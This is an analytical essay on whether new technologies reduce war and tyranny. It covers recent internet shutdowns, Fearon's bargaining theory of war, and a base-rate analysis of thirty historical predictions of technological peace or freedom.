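In October 2025 Tanzania's government turned off the internet for five days around an election. By the official count, President Samia Suluhu Hassan won almost 98 percent of the vote. Maria Sarungi, a Tanzanian activist, told Access Now that security forces killed thousands of people during the blackout, though the number is disputed. People filmed the killings and released the videos when the connection came back, but the president stayed in office.

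Iran's government went further. After protests spread across the country in January 2026, it shut down almost all internet access for 20 days, according to VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026). When the United States and Israel attacked in late February, the government began an 88-day blackout. By May, internet providers were selling access to the global network at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance. The authorities also jammed signals from the Starlink satellites that some Iranians used to get around the blackout. Worldwide, shutdowns aimed at satellite internet had already risen from four in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

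Russia is trying to make internet shutdowns less damaging to itself. Since September 2025 it has kept a list of approved services that must keep working when the rest of the internet is off. *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026) describes one of them, a messaging app called Max that Freedom House considers full of surveillance features. VK, the social network that helped Russians organize in 2011, is also on the list. Durov had lost control of the company and left Russia in 2014.

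Shutdowns don't always save a government. Bangladesh cut the internet during student protests in July 2024, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country a few weeks later. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, which set off protests by young people who were already angry about corruption. Police shot some of the protesters, and the prime minister resigned the day after the protests began. Protesters then used the chat service Discord to debate who should lead an interim government. But Nepal was a democracy, so the protesters did not bring down a dictator.

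The shutdowns are evidence that the rulers who order them see the internet as a threat. A blackout damages banks and businesses, so a government that thought the internet only helped it would not order one. Clinton was right that an open network frightens autocrats, but he didn't expect that they could turn it off, or that some of them would learn to run an economy while censoring the internet.

### Sixteen years of decline

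Internet freedom fell for the 16th year in a row, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), the latest edition of Freedom House's annual *Freedom on the Net* survey. Freedom House, an American organization that promotes democracy, scores countries out of 100 on how easily people can get online, how much the government censors, and whether it respects users' rights. In the year to May 2026, conditions got worse in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and better in eight. Radio Farda reports that Iran's score fell from 13 to 9. Only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries the survey rates as free, according to Hendrix and Jahangir's *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (2026).

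That last figure is probably too low. American funding cuts forced Freedom House to shrink the survey from 72 countries the year before to 38, which have about 71 percent of the world's internet users. Users in free countries that it no longer assesses aren't counted in the total. Because of the cuts, its staff also now write most of the assessments with less help from local researchers. The long decline is clearer than the figure for any single year.

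The improvements are more useful for judging cause and effect, because in the two countries that improved most, the ruler fell before the internet became freer. Bangladesh improved most for the second year running and had its first year since 2016 without a shutdown. The Gambia, whose dictator Yahya Jammeh left in 2017 after losing an election, came second. These gains may not last. In November 2026, a group of organizations asked Bangladesh's government, in Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh* (2026), to restore digital safeguards that had been "stripped away".

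### Verdicts on the internet

| Claim | Did it happen? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The microchip will bring down totalitarianism (Reagan) | No: it fell in Europe, but not in China | No clear effect |
| Governments will fail to control the internet (Barlow, Clinton) | No, many have succeeded | The reverse happened |
| Trade and the internet will move China toward freedom faster than isolation would (Clinton) | Unclear | Cannot be judged |
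| The internet will expose bad governments and help people to organize (Diamond) | Yes, under some conditions | Partly true |
| Dictators will use the internet for surveillance and propaganda (Morozov) | Yes | Came true |

The strong claims failed. European communism did fall, as Reagan expected, but mostly for other reasons. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom declined in 2025 for the 20th consecutive year. Over those two decades, the share of the world's people online rose from about one in six to nearly three in four. The timing alone doesn't show that the internet caused the decline, because freedom might have declined even more without it. Stronger evidence against Reagan's claim comes from a 2015 study, in which Rød and Weidmann found that the spread of the internet had no measurable effect on whether autocracies became more democratic.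 They also found that the autocracies most determined to control information had adopted the internet faster. Barlow and Clinton did worse than Reagan, because they expected governments to lose control of the internet, and many governments now censor it, use it to watch people and switch it off when they choose.

No one can test Clinton's weak claim about China, because no one knows how the country would have developed if it had stayed out of the WTO. The Chinese are far richer than they were in 2000, and many have more freedom in their private lives. But the country is, if anything, less free politically than when he spoke.

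Good evidence from Africa, Russia and the 3G study supports Diamond's claim, but the effects depend on an economic downturn, a stolen election or an uncensored connection. Morozov's claim that dictators would use the internet came true, but it was easier to satisfy, because dictators could use the internet and still be worse off than before it existed. Some have been willing to cut off internet access across whole countries, which suggests they think it has left them worse off.

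## Why do inventions change war and repression without ending them?

Whatever two governments end up with after a war, they could have agreed on it beforehand and saved the lives and the money. Both know this, so it is puzzling that they ever fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave an explanation that most political scientists now start from. It helps explain why an invention can remove one cause of war and leave wars almost as common as before.

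### A deal that both sides would prefer

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a province they could divide. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. If A's chance of winning is p and the two sides' costs are a and b, the range runs from p − a to p + b, and its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

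The fact that both governments expected to gain more from a war than they would lose therefore doesn't explain why they fought, since some deal would have given both of them more. This result assumes that governments don't seek out gambles, and that they can divide the prize or make up the difference with money or other concessions. European princes used to buy, sell and partition land quite freely, but nationalism has made that much harder.

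Two governments can fail to settle within the range because they disagree about who would win. If A thinks its chance is 80 percent, it demands at least 0.7. If B thinks A's chance is only 50 percent, it concedes at most 0.6, and no deal is possible. Their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 they would lose between them by fighting. Something like this happened before the war of 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty.

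Rival governments can't settle how strong each one is by telling each other, because each gets a better deal if it looks strong, so neither can take the other's word. In Fearon's model, state B can announce what it would fight for and faces no penalty for lying. It always makes whichever announcement would lead state A to demand least, so A learns nothing from it. Japan could not prove the quality of its army by describing it, and explaining its war plans would have spoiled them. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing its army, and doing so can cause the war.

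### Promises that nobody can enforce

War can also break out between governments that agree about how strong each one is. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. There is a deal that both would prefer to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no court or police force can make that government keep it.

Suppose the province yields 1 in each of two years, and the winner of a war this year would get it in both. A has a 30 percent chance of winning now but will have an 80 percent chance next year. Each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting. If B fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, A will need to leave it only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 next year, so B would get 1.1 even if A gave it the whole province this year. B therefore attacks. Both would do better if B got 0.7 each year, since B would then get 1.4 in total and A 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war.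 But B knows that A could break that agreement next year and get 0.9.

A country can attack a rival that is growing stronger because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rival to invade. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind most of the commitment problems that lead to war. A new weapon can cause such a shift. Powell also thinks scholars have overemphasized poor information as a cause of war. Britain was unsure for years what Adolf Hitler wanted, and went to war in 1939 once it understood. Many civil wars also continue after several years of fighting, when both sides usually know each other's strength quite well.

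An advantage to striking first also creates a commitment problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 75 percent if it attacks and 45 percent if B does. A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.65, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55, so no deal satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. More often it narrows the range of possible deals, so a smaller misjudgment can start a war.

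### What each invention would change

The four mechanisms that were supposed to bring peace between states each act on a different part of this model.

| Mechanism | What it would change | What could still cause a war |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Governments agree better about who would win and what each would fight for | Bluffing, and promises that nobody can enforce |
| Terrible weapons | War costs more | A sudden shift in power, or an advantage to striking first |
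| Futile attacks | Attackers are less likely to win | Disagreement about whether the defense is really stronger |
| Abundance | The prize is worth less compared with the cost of fighting | Quarrels over security or prestige, and uneven growth |

Contact does the least to prevent war, because sending a message faster does not make it more believable. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, suggest that closer financial ties could still help. A government that makes a threat may frighten investors. If it sticks to the threat while money leaves the country, it shows its resolve without using force, because a bluffer would avoid that loss. Gartzke and his colleagues found that countries with closer financial ties had fewer military disputes, even after allowing for trade and democracy. But this effect comes from shared capital markets, not from the contact that the telegraph's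 admirers expected to bring peace.

More terrible weapons increase the damage each side expects from war. If that damage rises from 0.1 to 0.4, A will settle for 0.4, even though it still believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and B will concede up to 0.9, so their disagreement no longer prevents a deal. However, Gartzke and colleagues argue that the economic cost of a conflict will usually fail to prevent disputes, because whatever makes one side reluctant to fight encourages the other to demand more. If that is right, the same should apply to the damage weapons do.

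We can check how far the argument goes with one of their examples. Two states, A and B, dispute $100 and are equally likely to win a war over it. War would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, but A doesn't know B's exact cost. Suppose A considers every cost in that range equally likely and can make only one take-it-or-leave-it demand. Its best demand is then $60, and the chance of war is 25 percent. If B's possible costs all rise by $10, A demands $65 and the chance of war falls to 12.5 percent. If A's cost also rises by $10, A demands $60 again, and B now accepts no matter what its cost is.

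So Gartzke and colleagues are right that A takes advantage of B's reluctance, but in this example that offsets only part of the gain in safety. The danger disappears entirely only when both sides would lose more from a war. This fits the record of nuclear weapons, which seem to have discouraged nuclear rivals from fighting each other but have left countries without them exposed to threats.

Powell adds another limit, which is that deterrence costs money every year. A government that spends 0.03 a year to deter a rival will spend as much in ten years as it would on a war costing 0.3. If it expects to win that war and end the threat, it may prefer to fight.

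Orville Wright's hope that attacks would become futile also makes sense in the model. If A's chance of winning is 45 percent when it attacks and 75 percent when B does, any division that gives A between 0.35 and 0.85 is safe. But the governments have to know that the defense is stronger. Fearon points out that military analysts in different countries can draw different conclusions about the same technology. They have the least evidence when nobody has used it in a major war, so a new weapon may increase disagreement even if it favors the defender.

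There is some evidence that abundance makes war less likely. In *A Modern Peace*, Chatagnier and Castelli (2016) found that from 1960 to 2007, countries where industry made up more of the economy were less likely to enter a dispute that killed anyone. Democracy and capitalism did not account for the result. They argue that the government of an industrial country gains more by investing at home than by conquering land. But they attribute the Second World War, the deadliest in history, mainly to outdated ideologies. Such ideologies can survive in an industrial country, so their explanation offers limited reassurance about future wars. Countries also grow at different speeds, which shifts power between them.

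Fearon deliberately left out governments that enjoy fighting and leaders who keep the gains of war while their subjects suffer the losses. A more destructive weapon deters such a leader only if it threatens the leader too. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On that view, an invention can only make war more or less likely.

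### Has war become easier to afford?

Technology can also make fighting cheaper. Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, found that the number of pairs of countries in a military dispute rose by about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2001. There were about eight such disputes a year between 1871 and 1913, and about 45 a year in the 1990s. Trade and democracy also spread over this period, and many people had expected them to make the world more peaceful.

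Harrison and Wolf sum up their explanation as "Because we can." Weapons became more expensive, but their destructive power rose even faster. Governments learned to tax and borrow far more. Trade also reduced what some countries lost by fighting a neighbor, because they could buy what they needed from distant suppliers. Harrison and Wolf cite an estimate that globalization between 1970 and 2000 raised the chance of conflict from 3.7 to 4.5 percent for countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart.

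The obvious criticism is that the number of countries grew. Harrison and Wolf themselves report that the world had fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by 2001, so the number of possible pairs of countries rose from about a thousand to more than 17,000. The share of pairs in dispute shows no long-term rise and was lower at the end of the period than in the 1870s.

In *Wars are becoming less frequent*, Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) object that most of these disputes were not wars. For example, the data count Canada's seizure of four American fishing boats in 1997 as a use of force. Only 313 of the 1,553 disputes in that category had any recorded deaths. They also suspect that many minor disputes of the nineteenth century are missing because nobody reported them. Using a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, they found that wars between states had become rarer, with none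 from 2004 to 2010. Their figures end well before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In a reply under the same title, Harrison and Wolf conceded that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more precise than "war". But they argued that the growing number of states is part of the cause, not a flaw in the count. If a new autocracy joins a world of 187 countries, and each of its 187 pairings has a 0.3 percent chance of a dispute in a given year, it has a 43 percent chance of at least one dispute that year. They also pointed out that minor disputes made up a larger share of the data in the late nineteenth century than later, which would be unexpected if most of the early ones had gone unrecorded.

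Gleditsch and Pickering are right about wars, and the 2 percent figure is not evidence that wars have become more frequent. Their criticism of the explanation is weaker. They say that cheaper arms need not make war more likely if they are cheaper for everyone, because the balance between any two countries stays the same. That is true of each side's chance of winning, but in Fearon's model the cost of fighting also matters. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.05 for both sides, the range of acceptable deals shrinks by half. Their better argument is that the price of arms is only part of the cost of war, which also includes destruction and lost business. Technology has pushed these costs in opposite directions, which may be one reason its overall effect on the frequency of war is hard to see.

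### A dictator's two problems

Predictions that technology will free people from despots usually picture a conflict between a ruler and the people. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) argues that dictators face threats both from the population they have to control and from the insiders they have to share power with, such as generals, ministers and party bosses. By Svolik's count, insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who were forced out in the six decades after the Second World War, while popular uprisings and public pressure for democracy account for only about a fifth.

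Printing presses and phones in the hands of subjects mainly make the population harder to control. They can also turn insiders against a ruler, since generals who see a huge crowd may decide the ruler is no longer worth defending. But a ruler who keeps the generals loyal can survive a great deal of unpopularity.

Keeping a dictator's allies loyal is a commitment problem because, as Svolik points out, no independent authority in a dictatorship can enforce an agreement, and violence ultimately settles disputes. The ruler may promise to share power and then use the position to take more, and the allies can threaten a coup to prevent this. Svolik had analyzed this standoff earlier in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) argues that dictators who cannot credibly promise not to abuse their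 friends are in permanent danger of being overthrown. Ruling parties and elections can make the promise more believable, so institutions that look like steps toward democracy can help a dictatorship last.

The same problem helps explain why one despot so often follows another. The people who take over after a revolt may promise free elections, but nobody can punish them if they break that promise. Rivals who expect them to break it have a reason to seize power first. Technology can help protesters fill a square, but it does not create courts that can enforce an election result, or an army that will obey those courts.

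A tool that everyone can use does not necessarily favor the people over their ruler. Suppose the opposition can bring 20,000 people into the streets, and the police can disperse 30,000. A new technology then makes both sides five times as effective. The opposition can now bring out 100,000 people, but the police can disperse 150,000, so the ruler is as safe as before even though the protests look far more impressive.

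Subjects benefit from a new technology only if it does more for them than for their ruler. It may, at least for a while, because the police already had files, telephones and a chain of command, and the opposition may have had none of these. But a ruler can ban the opposition from using the technology, and does not have to persuade thousands of strangers to trust one another, as the opposition does.

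### How rivals and rulers catch up

People whom an invention puts at a disadvantage have a strong reason to respond to it. A rival army can copy a weapon or find a defense against it, and a ruler can buy the same equipment or train the police to deal with it. These responses take time, so an invention tends to look more decisive in its first few years than it turns out to be, and many predictions date from those years.

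In Harrison and Wolf's account, no European ruler in the sixteenth century could collect more than about 5 percent of national income in central revenue. The Dutch and English governments later raised this to 10 and then 20 percent, partly because lenders and taxpayers had come to trust them. By the First World War, the liberal democracies could put half or more of their national income into fighting, while the Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires struggled to mobilize their resources. Free governments had lost this advantage by the Second World War, when Nazi Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union put 60 to 70 percent into fighting. Their rulers had learned to use nationalism and modern repression to raise what democracies raised from willing taxpayers.

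The dictators did not catch up in trade. Britain imported most of its food, yet it kept its people nearly as well fed as in peacetime through both world wars because it could buy from the other side of the world. Its enemies could have copied that only by becoming open trading countries long before the war. An advantage probably lasts longer when rivals can't copy it without giving up something they want to keep. Bill Clinton thought the internet would mean China had to choose between innovation and political control, but the Communist Party found a way to have both.

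An advantage that is going to fade can itself be dangerous, because everyone can see the shift in power coming and the country that is ahead has a reason to fight before the others catch up.

Nuclear deterrence is unusual because a rival's response can strengthen it. When the Soviet Union built its own bomb, the United States lost its lead, but from then on a war threatened both countries with ruin. This is probably partly why deterrence has lasted so much longer than the advantages other new weapons gave.

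### Who makes the predictions

Many of the people who predicted peace or freedom had something to sell or a policy to defend. Guglielmo Marconi's company sold wireless equipment, Alfred Nobel made explosives, and Clinton wanted Congress to pass a trade bill. Such people have more reason and more means than others to publish their hopes, which may be why so many of their predictions survive.

Fearon's point about announcements applies here. If a seller would say that a product brings peace whether or not it does, the claim is weak evidence. Suppose one invention in 20 makes war rarer, and inventors promise peace 90 percent of the time when the promise would be true and 80 percent of the time when it would be false. Hearing the promise should then raise the estimated chance that the invention will make war rarer from 5 percent to only about 5.6 percent. The promise doesn't count against the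 invention, but the invention has to be judged on other grounds.

The record gives some support for judging predictions separately from the predictor's financial interest. James Gordon Bennett, a newspaper editor who stood to gain from public interest in politics, correctly predicted that the telegraph would increase it. John Perry Barlow had no product to sell when he said, wrongly, that governments could not control the internet. Inventors also know more than most people about what their machines can do. Orville Wright was right that airmen would see a great deal of what the enemy was doing, but wrong about how governments would respond, a subject on which building airplanes gave him no special knowledge.

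Actions that required a predictor to give something up are better evidence of what he believed than his statements are. Nobel said that his factories might end war sooner than peace congresses would, but in his will he left money to the people who organized the congresses.

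## What base rate does the record give?

To judge a new promise of peace or freedom, we can start by counting how often earlier ones came true. The table lists thirty claims by date. The earliest came from Benjamin Franklin, who watched the first hot-air balloons and hoped they might convince rulers "of the folly of wars", according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He reasoned that no ruler could afford to guard a whole country against soldiers landing from the sky, but nobody built the fleet of balloons needed for such an invasion.

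Two claims are labeled "opposite" because they were predictions that technology would help despots. Three are labeled "other" because they were not about technology making war or tyranny rarer. Bernard Brodie's claim about deterrence counts as weak rather than conditional because the main nuclear powers met its condition by building forces that could survive an attack.

| Technology | Date | Claim | Strength | Mechanism | Score |
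|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 1784 | Rulers will see the folly of war (Franklin) | Weak | Terrible weapons | Cannot be judged |
| Printing | 1795 | Only free nations will remain (Condorcet) | Strong | Power to subjects | Cannot be judged |
| Printing | 1795 | Nobody can keep truth from the public (Condorcet) | Weak | Power to subjects | Partly true |
| Railways, steamships | 1832 | Nations will come together in peace (Chevalier) | Weak | Contact | Cannot be judged |
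| Telegraph | 1840s | Interest in public affairs will grow (Bennett) | Other | Faster news | Came true |
| Telegraph | 1858 | Old hostilities cannot survive | Strong | Contact | No clear effect |
| Atlantic cable | 1858 | Britain and the United States will stay at peace | Strong | Contact | Cannot be judged |
| Flying machines | 1864 | Frontiers and armies will vanish (Hugo) | Strong | Contact | No clear effect |
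| Machine gun | 1877 | Large armies will be unnecessary (Gatling) | Weak | Fewer soldiers needed | The reverse happened |
| Explosives | 1892 | Nations will disband armies that can destroy each other in a second (Nobel) | Conditional | Terrible weapons | Cannot be judged |
| Machine gun | 1897 | Rulers will be slower to go to war (*New York Times*) | Weak | Terrible weapons | Cannot be judged |
| Modern rifles | 1899 | A great war will be a stalemate ending in famine and revolution (Bloch) | Other | Futile attacks | Partly true |
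| Modern rifles | 1899 | The great powers will not fight one (Bloch) | Strong | Futile attacks | No clear effect |
| Telegraph, credit | 1910 | Governments that understand finance will give up wars of gain (Angell) | Conditional | Contact | Cannot be judged |
| Wireless | 1912 | War will be impossible (Marconi) | Strong | Contact, abundance | Cannot be judged |
| Airplane | 1915 | Fear of bombing will deter war | Strong | Terrible weapons | The reverse happened |
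| Airplane | 1917 | Wars between equals will stop (Wright) | Strong | Futile attacks | No clear effect |
| Radio | 1927 | Nations will understand each other (BBC) | Weak | Contact | No clear effect |
| Airplane | 1927 | An international air force will keep the peace (McDougall) | Conditional | Terrible weapons | Cannot be judged |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Either war or civilization must end (Russell) | Other | Terrible weapons | Cannot be judged |
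| Atomic bomb | 1945 | A world government will follow | Strong | Terrible weapons | No clear effect |
| Cheap guns | 1945 | The common people have a chance (Orwell) | Weak | Power to subjects | Partly true |
| Costly weapons | 1945 | An age of despotism will follow (Orwell) | Opposite | Power to rulers | No clear effect |
| Atomic bomb | 1946 | International control will remove the danger (Baruch) | Conditional | Terrible weapons | Cannot be judged |
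| Atomic bomb | 1946 | Nuclear powers will not fight each other (Brodie) | Weak | Terrible weapons | Partly true |
| Microchip | 1989 | Totalitarianism will fall (Reagan) | Strong | Power to subjects | No clear effect |
| Internet | 1996, 2000 | Governments will fail to control it (Barlow, Clinton) | Strong | Power to subjects | The reverse happened |
| Internet, trade | 2000 | China will move faster toward freedom (Clinton) | Weak | Power to subjects | Cannot be judged |
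| Internet | 2010 | It will expose bad governments and help people organize (Diamond) | Weak | Power to subjects | Partly true |
| Internet | 2011 | Dictators will use it for surveillance and propaganda (Morozov) | Opposite | Power to rulers | Came true |

### Strong claims

Eleven of the claims are strong, and ten of them failed. The other, that Britain and the United States would stay at peace, is hard to count either way, because the peace has lasted but began before the cable. Neither print nor wireless abolished war or tyranny. The predictions by Condorcet and Marconi have the verdict "cannot be judged" only because nobody can tell whether those technologies made war or tyranny rarer.

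The chance of success may be above zero even though all ten cases failed. Statisticians have two common ways to estimate it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that, before any evidence comes in, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, his method gives the next case a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys gave more initial weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent, and his method gives 0.5/(n + 1).

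A run of failures also limits how high the true rate could plausibly be. If each claim has a chance p of coming true, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5 percent cutoff gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because at any higher rate the chance of n failures in a row would be below 5 percent.

| How the strong claims are counted | Successes | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95 percent upper limit |
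|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mechanism once | 0 of 4 | 17% | 10% | 53% |
| Without two doubtful claims | 0 of 8 | 10% | 6% | 31% |
| All ten | 0 of 10 | 8% | 5% | 26% |
| All ten, with the Atlantic cable as a success | 1 of 11 | 15% | 13% | 36% |

The count is four because people kept making the same arguments about new machines. The ten claims rely almost entirely on four of them, which are contact between peoples, terrible weapons, the futility of attack, and power shifting to subjects. The two doubtful claims are about world government and control of the internet. People who called for a world government in 1945 were mostly saying what had to happen rather than predicting it, and a despot can lose control of the internet without losing power.

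### Why ten failures prove little by themselves

With no cases, both formulas give a 50 percent chance of success. That is a reasonable starting point for a coin of unknown bias but too high for the abolition of war. Much of the 5 to 17 percent comes from that starting point, because ten cases are too few to outweigh it.

The better reason for a low estimate is that war and autocracy have survived every technology so far, including many that nobody expected to end them. The Uppsala data show at least one state-based conflict in every year since 1946, a period that brought jet airliners, satellites, antibiotics for most of the world and the mobile phone. Autocracies have existed in every year too. Given that history, a starting estimate of 1 percent or less seems reasonable. The failed predictions lower that estimate very little. If 1 percent is held as firmly as if it rested on one success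 in 100 earlier cases, ten more failures reduce it to one in 110, or 0.9 percent.

Abolishing war is much harder than reducing it. Suppose an invention had a 95 percent chance of preventing each of the 65 state-based conflicts of 2025, independently of the others. About three would still have happened, and the chance of a year with none would have been under 4 percent. The invention would need about a 99 percent chance of preventing each conflict to have an even chance of preventing them all.

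Abolishing autocracy is hard for a similar reason. Suppose a technology gave every autocracy a 5 percent chance each year of becoming a democracy, and only 1 percent of democracies became autocracies each year. The world would settle at one autocracy for every five democracies, or about 30 autocracies among the 179 countries that V-Dem classifies. Getting to zero autocracies would require that no democracy ever became one.

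Both calculations treat countries separately, so these odds would not apply to a change that affected all countries at once, such as one authority holding all the world's serious weapons. That may be why people who wanted to abolish war, rather than reduce it, so often proposed a world government or an international air force.

### Weak claims

Of the ten weak claims, six have a clear enough outcome to judge. Four of those six, about printing, cheap guns, nuclear deterrence and the internet's help to protesters, were partly true. For s successes in n cases, Laplace's formula is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 63 percent here.

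That figure is too favorable to technology, because it leaves out the inventions whose admirers promised too much. A claim that an invention will abolish war implies that there will be fewer wars, and the scoring scale gives credit for such smaller effects. Eight of the strong claims have a clear enough verdict to include, and none was rated even "partly true". Adding them makes four successes in fourteen, which lowers Laplace's estimate to 31 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 54 percent.

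Of the other ten, seven had no clear effect and three had the opposite of the predicted effect. A technology that people expected to bring peace or freedom was therefore almost as likely to do the opposite as to help a little. By Laplace's rule, the chance of the opposite effect is 25 percent.

Most of the successes concern tyranny. Nine of the fourteen claims are about war between states, and only Brodie's was partly true, which gives an estimate of 18 percent. If John Mueller is right that the great powers would have stayed at peace without the bomb, Brodie's claim also fails and the estimate drops to 9 percent. Three of the five claims about rulers and subjects were partly true, for an estimate of 57 percent, but the verdicts on printing and cheap guns are generous. Counting both as failures lowers the estimate for rulers and subjects to 29 percent, and the estimate for all fourteen claims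 to 19 percent.

The count leaves out seven other claims, some strong and some weak, because nobody can judge them. If all seven technologies helped, the overall estimate would be 52 percent, and if none did, it would be 22 percent. A sensible starting estimate from this record is about 30 percent for a weak claim, and somewhat lower if the claim concerns war. But the count treats all successes as equal. If nuclear weapons prevented even one war between the superpowers, they mattered far more than the other three successes combined. The count also ignores the chance that they will one day cause a much worse war.

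### What is wrong with the sample

These thirty claims are not a random sample of what people predicted. Writers like to quote confident predictions that turned out to be ridiculous, so Marconi's line about war is much better remembered than the forecasts of his more careful contemporaries. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that people arguing about whether such forecasting is possible also choose their examples selectively, with one side listing a few old forecasts that look prescient and the other a few that failed badly.

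Suppose people made 100 predictions about an invention's effects and 10 came true. If later writers repeat half of the failures but only a fifth of the successes, a reader will find 45 failures and 2 successes, and will conclude that about 4 percent of such predictions come true, when the actual rate is 10 percent.

This bias hardly matters for strong claims. If a forgotten prediction that an invention would end war had been correct, there would be no war today, so finding more strong claims could only add failures. The bias does matter for weak claims, because a modest prediction that came true, such as James Gordon Bennett's about the telegraph and public affairs, is much easier to miss.

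A better method is to collect predictions from a fixed period, whether or not anybody still quotes them. Pew Research Center (2005) describes such a collection, made with Elon University, of what people said about the internet between 1990 and 1995. No similar collection exists for most of the older technologies. The table does not include the telephone, though Prusak (2013), in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, recalls a book by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool on what people in the early twentieth century hoped the telephone would do.

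The cases also depend on one another. Four of the thirty claims are about aircraft and four about the atomic bomb. Many of the claims were wrong because neither better information nor more frightening weapons enabled governments to trust one another's promises. A standard formula for the effective number of cases is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between their outcomes. For ten cases, a correlation of only one sixth reduces the effective number to four. Since all ten strong claims failed, their outcomes cannot show what the correlation is.

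Technical predictions can share a cause of failure too. Dan Wang's *Technological predictions*, which covers forecasts from 1903 to 1970, suggests that many of those that failed would have had a chance if energy had become extremely cheap, as many people in the 1950s expected. Marconi's forecast relied partly on the same hope. Twenty predictions that all assume cheap energy are in some ways one prediction, and they might all start to come true together if energy became cheap.

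Hardly any of the claims had a deadline. Condorcet's world of free nations may still arrive, so we can say only that his prediction has not come true in 231 years. The lack of deadlines matters less for forecasts with a limited horizon. All ten of the strong claims have had at least 26 years, and none came true within 25 years of being made. The record is therefore better evidence about what a technology will do in one generation than about what it will ever do.

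Four claims were conditional, and governments never did what two of them required. Two refusals are weak evidence about whether governments would refuse again, since by the same 5 percent standard they are consistent with a chance of agreement as high as 78 percent. Alfred Nobel's condition is harder to judge. Since the 1950s, hydrogen bombs have been able to destroy two army corps more or less as he imagined, but no nuclear power has disbanded its army. Counting this as an eleventh failed strong claim would barely change the estimates.

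Finally, people can disagree about whether a prediction came true, and the choice of judge can affect the base rate more than any formula. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy on 147 predictions. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list that Diamandis had cited and found 7 percent accuracy. Predictions about war and tyranny are usually vaguer than Kurzweil's, so judges have even more room to be generous or harsh.

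### Did the pessimists do better?

The optimists were usually wrong, but the boldest pessimists have also been wrong so far. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium traces a century of popular predictions that technology would destroy civilization. He finds almost none during the Industrial Revolution and a great many after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that European civilization would be "wiped out" in the next war, by aircraft more than anything else. Clement Attlee expected much the same unless governments restrained air warfare. The war began seven years later and killed tens of millions of people, but European civilization survived.

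In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that cobalt bombs could spread lethal fallout for years, and many people came to fear that a nuclear war would kill everyone. By the 1980s people feared a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sun and cause worldwide famine. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of resources or poison the world.

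Landau-Taylor treats all of these as failures, which goes too far. Ehrlich set a date and was wrong. But the predictions about fallout and nuclear winter described what would follow a large nuclear war, which hasn't happened. Landau-Taylor argues that smoke from oil fires in 1991 and Canadian forest fires in 2017 was less dangerous than the nuclear-winter models implied. That is evidence against the models, but the fires didn't show what a hundred burning cities would do. *The Limits to Growth* was mostly about the twenty-first century, so it is too early for a final verdict.

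That leaves two predictions of catastrophe that events have fairly tested, Baldwin's and Ehrlich's, and both failed. Two failures would prove little in any case, and these prove even less because if either prediction had come true, there might be nobody left to record it. People can only compile a list of predicted apocalypses in a world where none has happened, so they would find that every prediction had failed even if the risk had been quite high. Predictions of peace do not have this problem, because people would still be around to record the ones that came true.

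A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Landau-Taylor himself notes that most rich countries required factories to clean up their waste in the 1970s, and that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Some warnings about pollution were therefore useful even though their predictions were wrong.

Predictions that technology would make tyranny permanent have not done well either. George Orwell's age of despotism has not arrived. The Soviet Union controlled the country's presses, transmitters and telephone exchanges, but still fell after 74 years. These predictions can never be fully confirmed, because any surviving tyranny could still fall.

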